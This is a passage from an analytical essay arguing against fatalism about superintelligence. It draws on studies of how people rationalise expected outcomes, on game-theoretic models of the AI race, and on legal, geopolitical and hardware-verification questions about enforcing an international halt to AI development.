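In the week before the November 2000 presidential election, researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Everyone read a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one percent. One version had Al Gore winning 51% to 43%, another had George W. Bush winning by the same margin, and three fell in between. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

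Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, and a Gore presidency as more desirable when Gore seemed likely to win. Democrats likewise rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party did not change their ratings, presumably because they cared less about the result.

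An election forecast also reflects what other voters think, so the partisans might have been following the crowd. In a second study, 203 Stanford students read an estimate by the university's trustees that tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing over the next three years. Each student read about either an increase or a decrease, which was either very large or small. Students found a large increase less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large decrease less desirable when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change did not affect how they felt about it.

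These were shifts in degree, since students always preferred paying less and each party still strongly preferred its own candidate. Students also seem to have only partly believed the forecasts. When Kay and colleagues asked another 183 students how likely the tuition change was, those who had read "80%" answered 6.0 on average on a nine-point scale, and those who had read "20%" answered 4.3.

If people react to forecasts about AI in the same way, calling superintelligence inevitable could affect them in two stages. First they conclude that acting makes no difference, which lowers d. Then they begin to think the outcome might not be so bad, which lowers L, the loss they expect from it. Hearing that a campaign could succeed might persuade someone who is merely resigned to join it, but it would matter much less to someone who has also come to accept superintelligence.

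### Certain bans and uncertain bans

Other psychologists had found the opposite reaction, known as reactance, in which people who lose a freedom want it more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the reaction depended on whether people saw any chance of escape. They told 76 undergraduates that experts had concluded lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

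Compared with the first group, students liked lower limits more if they thought the law was certain and less if they thought it was only probable. The effects came from students who drove often, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the probable one. The coefficients were close to zero among those who rarely drove.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most also read that a ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely, either in the United States or in India. People who read that a US ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that it was very likely or somewhat likely said that it mattered more, by about the same amount in both groups. News of a ban in India had no such effects. This counts against the explanation that people took a law nobody opposed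 to be a good one, because they could have drawn the same conclusion about a law in India.

Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that people are better off giving up if they can do nothing about a restriction. But if they have a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates them to fight.

The experiments were small (the first had about 25 students per group), and several results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results are also hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students came to terms with a large increase that was only likely. One possible reason is that a ban stops people from doing something they were free to do, and the students who read about a probable speed limit also read about a vote that might still stop it.

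If that is the reason, the same forecast about AI could provoke either acceptance or anger, depending on its wording. "Superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years" mentions nobody responsible and no way to prevent it. "A few companies will probably build superintelligence within ten years unless Congress stops them" is just as pessimistic, but it mentions both, and people might resent it more. This is a guess, since no experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that AI is inevitable makes them oppose it less. Researchers could easily adapt the speed-limit experiment by telling one group that superintelligence is certain and another that it is probable but that governments could still prevent it.

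People also seem to need some attention to spare before they resent a restriction. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Most people hear about AI policy while they are busy with something else.

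### The day a change takes effect

People may become even more accepting of an expected change once it happens. Laurin (2018) tested this in three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. In the first, a survey about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles, people who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

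The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places, then were surveyed again either just before the law took effect or after it. Those surveyed again before the ban gave much the same estimates. Those surveyed after it reported that they had done less of their smoking there than they first estimated, as if to persuade themselves that the ban barely affected them.

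In the third study, 621 Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Ratings rose after the inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly that day. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, ratings rose whether or not people had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, and the rise seemed to happen because the presidency now felt real.

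Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so for now this effect would apply to the AI that people already live with. A chatbot in every school may seem alarming as a proposal but ordinary a month after it arrives. If people get used to each step before the next one comes, they may never object to more than one step at a time, and may never decide whether to go all the way from today's systems to superintelligence.

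### A ban would gain acceptance too

Nothing in these experiments favours technology over restraint. In the 2012 experiments, people came to accept a restriction, and two of the three field studies were also about bans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that opinion polls overestimate the opposition a new policy will meet once it is in force. A law that halted the development of more capable AI should benefit in the same way, and engineers and investors who dreaded it would probably dislike it somewhat less after it passed.

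The form of the halt might affect how hard people resist it. Laurin and colleagues call a restriction absolute if it is complete, certain and permanent, and non-absolute if it has exceptions, is temporary, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. By that definition, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter was non-absolute, and a lasting ban with inspectors would be close to absolute. If the theory is right, people who depend on AI would fight the pause harder than the ban, even though the ban would restrict them far more. But Laurin and colleagues tested only uncertainty about whether a law would pass, not temporary laws or laws with exceptions.

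Supporters of a halt are still at a disadvantage. People accept the race more readily because it is already under way, while a ban would gain that advantage only after it took effect. Until then a ban is uncertain, and that was the condition in which people with the most to lose resented restrictions. If campaigners responded by calling a ban inevitable, the claim would be false at present, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to help.

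There are probably also limits to what people can get used to. Laurin and colleagues suggest that some changes are too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcing that the state would arrange all marriages. Expected extinction might belong in that category. Laurin and colleagues also thought their findings might help explain the uprisings in the Middle East at the time. Citizens who think a regime is permanent make excuses for it, but when they see similar regimes fall, they may start to resent their own. A single enforced limit on AI in one large country might similarly change how people feel about the rest of the race.

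### Telling a forecast from a refusal to choose

Some people who call superintelligence inevitable are making a forecast, and it could be right even if it discourages people. When Blumenthal said that a pause wouldn't happen, he was predicting what companies and governments would do, and he turned out to be correct.

Fisher and Severini distinguish people who call AI's transformation of society certain from people who call it probable. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second group. He wrote in 2009 that the transformation depends on two conditions: technological progress has to continue, and superintelligence has to be feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. Calling the transformation inevitable hides the fact that people could decide to change the first condition.

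Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record in both directions. Starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, expected in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini therefore think that anyone who predicts AGI needs a strong argument. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, which makes such a prediction easier to defend. But rapid progress is evidence of what people can build if they keep trying, not evidence that they have to keep trying.

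Someone making a real forecast can usually give a date and a probability, and can say what would change them. The date matters because superintelligence could be inevitable within the next thousand years but avoidable for the next fifty. A forecaster should also stick to the forecast when it is inconvenient. If a company's lobbyist responds to a proposed ban by saying that nothing can stop AI, but says that a modest safety rule would cripple the industry, he needs to explain how both can be true.

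The speaker's power over the outcome also matters. A nurse who says that superintelligence is coming is only making a prediction, since she has almost no influence on it. Blumenthal had one vote in a hundred and the chair of a subcommittee, so his remark was mostly a prediction, but he could have added how he would vote on a pause. The head of a leading AI company who says the same thing is partly announcing his own plans. Asking him whether his company would stop if all its competitors did could show how large that part is. If he says yes, he is forecasting what the others will do, but if he says no, he has made a choice and is wrong to call it inevitable.

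## The claim that competition blocks every halt

Many fatalists say that every company and country in the race to superintelligence will carry on because it expects the others to. This is their best argument. Unlike the idle argument about fate, it rests on facts about money, weapons and computer chips, so people can check it.

### The argument in full

Any company or government that stopped would leave the chance of enormous rewards to those that continued. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, companies want to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by automating human labour. Governments talk publicly about economic leadership, but he thinks they privately see human-level AI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons.

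No one can count on the others to stop, either. A government could sign an agreement and then carry on in secret, and even one that complied would struggle to prove it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows how a developer could prove it had deleted a dangerous model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies of a model's weights on many chips.

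Cheating also gets easier with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. In a few years, hundreds of companies might be able to build a system that only a few can build today, and any one of them could ruin an agreement among the rest.

If the argument from competition is entirely right, a campaign for a halt would fail even if it won over a whole country. Much of the argument is right, but it rules out a halt only if developers would still want to race when they could be confident that the others had stopped.

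### Two games

In a model with made-up payoffs, two developers each choose whether to halt or race. Each gets 4 if both halt and 2 if both race, while a developer that halts alone gets 0. Whether competition blocks a halt depends on how much a developer gets by racing alone.

| A developer's payoff | If the other halts | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
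| Race, in an assurance problem | 3 | 2 |

If a developer gets 5 by racing alone, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 by racing and 4 by halting if the other halts, and 2 by racing and 0 by halting if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 4 if both halted. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that was certain the other would halt would do better by racing.

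Now suppose that racing alone pays only 3, because an uncontrolled AI also harms its builder. Each developer then prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races, which makes this an assurance problem. If q is the chance that the other developer halts, the average payoffs are:

halting = 4q

racing = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Halting is better when 4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3. Two developers who trust each other that much will both halt, and two who don't will both race.

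A modest risk of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 if the AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't, which makes a catastrophe no worse than losing the race. A 40% chance of losing control lowers the average payoff to 3. Any chance above 20% lowers it below 4, the payoff when both developers halt, though a developer who put the chance only slightly above 20% would halt only if almost certain that the other would too.

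Fatalists often assume, without arguing for it, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They say that if America stops, China will win, and they take for granted that winning would benefit China. But a fatalist who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone has reason to doubt that a country would gain by continuing to race after its rival stopped.

Defenders of this claim could reply that what matters is how the developers themselves see the payoffs. Trump dismisses the danger, and a government that expects to control whatever it builds will see a prisoner's dilemma and race. Its rival will then race too, even if it would have preferred a joint halt. So one confident racer can keep everyone racing. But then the obstacle is that racer's opinion about the danger, which can change.

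Some of those involved say they would prefer a mutual halt, as in an assurance problem. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The blogger Scott Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). Such statements are easy to make for anyone who doesn't expect to have to act on them.

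If a joint pause fails, Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who openly want America to dominate. In an assurance problem he is right about the behaviour, because a developer that distrusts the others races just as hard as one that wants to win. But the distrustful developer would stop if it had good evidence that the others had stopped.

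One company could try to provide that evidence by stopping first, for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading lab stop its research on more capable AI, move the staff to safety and products, and resume training if nobody follows. This would raise the payoff from halting alone. If that payoff were 1 instead of 0, a developer would need only a 1/2 chance that the other would halt, instead of 2/3. Irving warns that companies may find such a conditional pause harder than it sounds, because they would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others were responding.

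### A race with more than two teams

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

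A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

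s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity therefore make every team less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because skimping on safety is less likely to decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

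| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

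Fatalists can find some support here, because most of these races are dangerous even though every team suffers from the disasters it causes. The prospect of harm to itself doesn't always make a team careful. But the risk also depends on things that people can change. When five teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements that let everyone race less recklessly.

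In this model, a disaster is usually more likely when teams know more about each other, which is awkward for supporters of a halt. Inspectors who check that rivals have stopped may also learn who was ahead. If the agreement then collapsed, the teams would resume racing with more knowledge of each other than before.

### Whether the people in charge could simply agree

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the problem is as hard as game theory suggests. In April, Grace (2026) pointed out in *An easy coordination problem?* that the people racing while warning of a huge risk included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. She asked whether a pause would really not happen if these four decided together that they wanted one. They would also need China's leader, so she asked whether the obstacle was that nobody could contact him, that he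 couldn't be reasoned with, or that they had nothing he wanted.

In September the four agreed to a slowdown, though not a halt. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the other three publicly accepted Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the agreement.

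Grace was right that the company heads could quickly reach an agreement in principle, but they wanted the government to make everyone comply. A company head who stopped might also lose his job to someone who promised investors that work would resume. Grace's questions make the obstacles more specific but don't show that they are small.

Competitors who agree to stop might also be breaking American law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

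Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but nobody can rely on the others.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One company's failure would still stop another's work.
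- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

To prove an illegal agreement, a plaintiff would use the same commitments and checks that would make a pause work. Pleading safety might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

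Congress could largely remove the antitrust obstacle by requiring companies to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Regulators could also issue guidance on safety agreements, and they have already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Antitrust law obstructs agreements among companies, but it doesn't prevent a halt by statute or treaty.

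### China

A national law would still leave China free to continue. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on. But he questions how a small lead in AI would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. If he is right, racing alone may benefit the United States much less than the argument about China implies.

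*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can people in China, and neither side wants to destroy itself. This is a good reason to doubt that China would race regardless of what America did. But a shared wish to survive isn't enough to produce a halt, because two governments can still race if neither trusts the other to stop (an assurance problem).

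China may also have less to gain from racing than Americans fear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls on chips, says that America has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. It also says that China depends on the West for more than 90% of its computing power for AI, and that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. Such figures go out of date quickly. If they are roughly right, a halt would free China from a race in which it is behind, and America could pause without immediately losing its lead, though that lead might also persuade American leaders that they can win.

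Public statements don't show that China is the main obstacle. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping asked for coordination, while Trump opposed global rules. But Xi risked little by asking, and nobody knows whether either leader would let the other's inspectors into his country's data centers.

### Catching a cheat

A halt would be easier to inspect if it covered only the training of new models. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used in training. Its members would track AI chips, check how they were used and ban dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI.

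Most proposals of this kind rely partly on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which seven include on-site inspectors but only four include verification mechanisms built into the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes starting with inspectors now. American and Chinese inspectors would get broad access to the leading AI companies, including their internal messages and work logs.

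Companies and governments may refuse to give rivals that much access, and the less intrusive methods aren't ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that checks on chip use could be trusted if, for example, they accounted for more than 95% of the computation or wiped the chips' memory every few minutes, but it identifies no prototype that good. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes most proposed ways of enforcing limits through hardware as policy ideas rather than designs that engineers could build.

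Barnett's crude fallback is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be expensive, because nobody could use those chips to run existing models either. But it means rivals could check on each other even without a cheap and private way to do it. Secret data centers are a harder problem, since inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

They wouldn't need to catch every cheat. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that inspectors have a chance k of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to start racing again. Both developers then get 2, so the average payoff from cheating is:

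5(1 − k) + 2k = 5 − 3k

If k is 1/3, cheating has a payoff of 4, the same as a joint halt. If k is 2/3, the payoff is 3, as in the assurance problem. Inspections also protect the honest developer, which would now need only a 2/5 chance, instead of 2/3, that the other would halt. All this depends on inspectors discovering a secret superintelligence project before it is finished.

### Controlling the chips

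Making AI chips is much harder than copying software onto them. Every top AI chip requires machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* names the Dutch company ASML as their only maker. *AI breakout time* puts the price of one such machine at $400 million, which makes sales much easier to trace than sales of $40,000 items. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers make the memory those chips need.

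The companies that use the chips are also few. Borretti counts two at the frontier, leaving out Google, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. He wonders how anything so centralised could be inevitable. Governments would find it easier to stop a few huge projects than thousands of small ones, though the owners of huge projects can also afford a lot of lobbying.

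Stopping the sale of new chips would not affect those already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips without built-in monitoring would stay in use for years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. That exceeds the 100,000 that Barnett gives as the upper figure for training a leading model, although nobody has shown that the smuggled chips are all in one place.

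A developer might be able to evade a halt by training a model on many small clusters instead of in one conspicuous data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the method might not work for much larger models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that someone will get round any single control, so it recommends using several at once, which are harder to evade.

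### Chips that can run AI but not train it

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train AI. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he describes a "hardwired pause", which he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would make "inference-only" chips that could only run approved models. Even stolen or smuggled chips couldn't be used to train a more capable model. His earlier plan, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, was to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. The new one would let businesses keep using AI.

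At least one company has already built a chip along these lines, though its aim was speed rather than enforcing a halt. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes how the startup Taalas built a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip, which ran it about 48 times faster than Nvidia's chips. Apart from minor adjustments, changing the model means making a new chip. This is a commercial weakness while companies release new models every few months, but it would matter much less during a halt. The Taalas chip doesn't show that the design would work for models many times larger.

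The plan also has to deal with existing chips. Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them, though this assumes that governments are willing to look. For every ten million chips, up to 10,000 could still be missing, and 10,000 is the lower of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so they would be dangerous only if someone could gather them or link them together.

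An inference-only chip can't train models, but a good enough approved model running on it could still invent better training methods. Someone could then test those methods on hidden ordinary chips. Governments would therefore have to start the halt before such models existed, or approve only weaker ones.

### Better methods on fewer chips

Chip controls work less well as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the number needed falls to a third every year, one chip will be enough in about ten and a half years. If it falls by a factor of 60 every year, one chip will be enough in less than three years. Barnett cites both rates as estimates of past progress. He thinks limits on computing power would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip was enough.

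This calculation assumes that methods keep improving as fast during a halt as before it. A halt could slow this improvement by banning research as well as training. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so recruiting them for a secret government project might expose it. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inspectors would struggle to detect some kinds of progress, such as better training data. And if AI systems could do the research, restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective.

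Some people oppose a pause because they think it would work too well. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a wave of investment, and that a pause would probably end it and bring on an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. The writer fears that people would then never build superintelligence. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of stopping for an extremely long time by accident, because people are unlikely to forget about anything so valuable. If wolajacy is right about investment, the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to what would happen during a halt.

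### What would have to be true

A forecast that there will be no halt in the next few years is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody can stop the race. The stronger claim needs at least one obstacle that nobody could remove in time. These are the main candidates:

| What would have to be true | What people know in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least one indispensable government or company would race whatever it learned about the danger | Trump opposes global rules. Nobody knows whether a disaster would change his mind or a successor's. |
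| No inspection could convince rivals that the others had stopped | Cheap and private methods aren't ready. Nobody has tried inspectors throughout the labs or switching off the chips. |
| Hidden chips would be enough to build superintelligence | Smuggling is real, but training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of chips, and most AI chips are in large data centers. |
| Better methods would put superintelligence within many people's reach despite a halt | Past progress was fast, but estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. Nobody knows the rate under a halt. |

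Nobody has established or ruled out any of these conditions. Some would be much easier to reverse than others. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones include two that pessimists often mention, governments' refusal of inspections and the political influence of AI companies. The almost impossible ones include improvements in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

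The claim that nobody can stop the race could therefore be false today and become true later. Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Fatalists face the same ignorance, so they can't show that the point has already passed.

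## Resignation among AI researchers and inside AI companies

For about twenty years, the people most worried about superintelligence tried to work out how to make it safe and made little effort to stop anyone from building it. Many of them thought a halt was too unrealistic to discuss. This began to change in 2022. By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were saying they would slow down or stop under certain conditions, while they continued to build more capable models.

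### Safety research instead of a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns for a halt, originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to give an AI the right aims. Over the next two decades it helped build a community of people concerned about the risks of AI, worked on theory, and then tried a more engineering-heavy approach. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the engineering effort had "largely failed".

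The institute's leaders knew that governments could in principle agree to stop. But the obstacles seemed so obvious that they put much more hope in a technical solution, despite the slow progress. They spoke mainly to people who might do the research, so they had little experience of how politicians or the public would react. They expected a campaign for a halt to fail, so they worked on the technical problem without trying one.

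### Expecting to lose and trying anyway

By April 2022 Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope in the technical work too. In an essay known as "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and would almost certainly die. He published it on April Fools' Day, and the title was partly a joke, but he meant the argument. Since survival was out of reach, he suggested that people aim to improve the odds anyway and take pride in each improvement. He measured this "dignity" on a logarithmic scale, where p is humanity's chance of survival:

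dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point on this scale, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. A project that looks pointless when survival is very unlikely therefore counts as much as one that looks impressive when the chances are even.

These two improvements are far from equal in the formula for the gain from acting, because one adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the other adds almost 17 points. The scale is better for morale than for deciding when to work hardest. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. He had worked hardest when the chances seemed around 50%, and he was now taking some time off.

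He also warned against escaping bad news by giving up, or by adopting an unlikely plan and acting as though it would work on the grounds that everyone was doomed otherwise. He thought people who relied on such plans would soon lose touch with reality and be unable to benefit if something unexpectedly went right. He still thought effort changed the odds, so he was a pessimist rather than a fatalist.

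Some readers found this hard to live by. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the gloomy premises for the sake of argument, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing". A losing card player who plays to his outs makes the moves that would win if the right card came up. This resembles the planning Yudkowsky warned against, although a card player can do it while knowing exactly how unlikely the card is.

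### Grace's list of reasons

During 2022 Katja Grace talked to many people who feared AI about why they weren't trying to slow it down. In December she set out their reasons and argued against them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She was most struck by the double standard of people who were willing to try designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate the people building a dangerous one. If Yudkowsky had judged alignment that way in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

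| Reason for dismissing a slowdown | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Careful companies and countries would slow down, and reckless ones would win. | Winning is worth little if the AI kills the winner too. Even under milder assumptions, racing isn't clearly the best choice. |
| Campaigners would have to convince nearly everyone. | Strangers she talked to often took the danger seriously, and convincing about ten leaders of AI labs might be enough. |
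| It would betray friends in the AI industry. | Many of them fear AI too, and they have no right to endanger the world. |
| It would gain only a year or two. | A year gives people time for more research, and politics and public opinion can change quickly. |
| Regulators don't understand AI. | Slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work. |
| Safety research is more useful when AI is more advanced, so people should save any delay for later. | This might be true, and so might the opposite. |

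Yudkowsky argued in "Death with Dignity" that restraint would gain little time. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that a year for eight billion people is eight billion person-years, and that only a small part of that time has to be useful.

She also suspected people of having motives they were less likely to defend: some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from old age, while others found the project of building a mind fascinating or disliked the idea of obstructing anyone's work. She noticed a habit of all-or-nothing thinking, too. People dismissed a delay as worthless if it couldn't last forever, and assumed that if companies had some incentive to build AI, they couldn't resist it. Someone who thinks this way will go from pessimism to fatalism, because they will treat a small chance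 of success as no chance at all.

She also thought it was a mistake to ask what "we" could do. "We" usually meant the United States or the small community of AI safety researchers, and people stopped thinking when that group had no good options. But if only fear of China kept America from accepting restraints, China could propose a slowdown and America would agree. Someone who knew this could try telling people in China.

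Grace's charge of a double standard is fair, but the two projects are difficult in different ways. A small team can do alignment research without anyone's permission, and failure usually does little harm. A slowdown needs the cooperation of people who profit from speed, and a partial success could restrain only the careful ones. Grace also had thin evidence that the public was easy to convince, since much of it came from conversations with Uber drivers. But she claimed only that people should think seriously about the subject before dismissing it, and the table is enough to support that.

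Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers a different defence of those who ignored the idea of a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the risks on the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are a "gold mine" for such research. On this view, researchers who didn't campaign for a pause had sensible priorities and weren't resigned. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, so people who don't ask for a pause until it would be useful may get it too late.

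### How MIRI changed its mind

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by international agreement. His institute also began calling for a moratorium that year. It said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, which left less time for a technical solution, and that people outside the field had listened. Yudkowsky's article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking each participant for their probability of doom.

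MIRI wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Even a plan with a 2% chance of success is the best choice if every alternative is less likely to work, so a person can become more pessimistic overall and also more willing to campaign for a halt.

Not everyone at the institute agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, expected more from persuading decision makers at the labs with technical evidence than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years. The institute's fallback, if governments weren't ready for a moratorium, was to prepare the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

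MIRI had hardly tested its earlier pessimistic forecast about the public. When it did, part of the forecast turned out to be wrong. The forecast that governments would not agree to a halt has held up so far.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who work at AI companies and fear AI often defend their jobs with a replacement argument. If they left, somebody less careful would do the same work, so leaving would change nothing or make matters worse. Whether this is true depends on three quantities:

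risk removed by leaving = h(1 − r) − b

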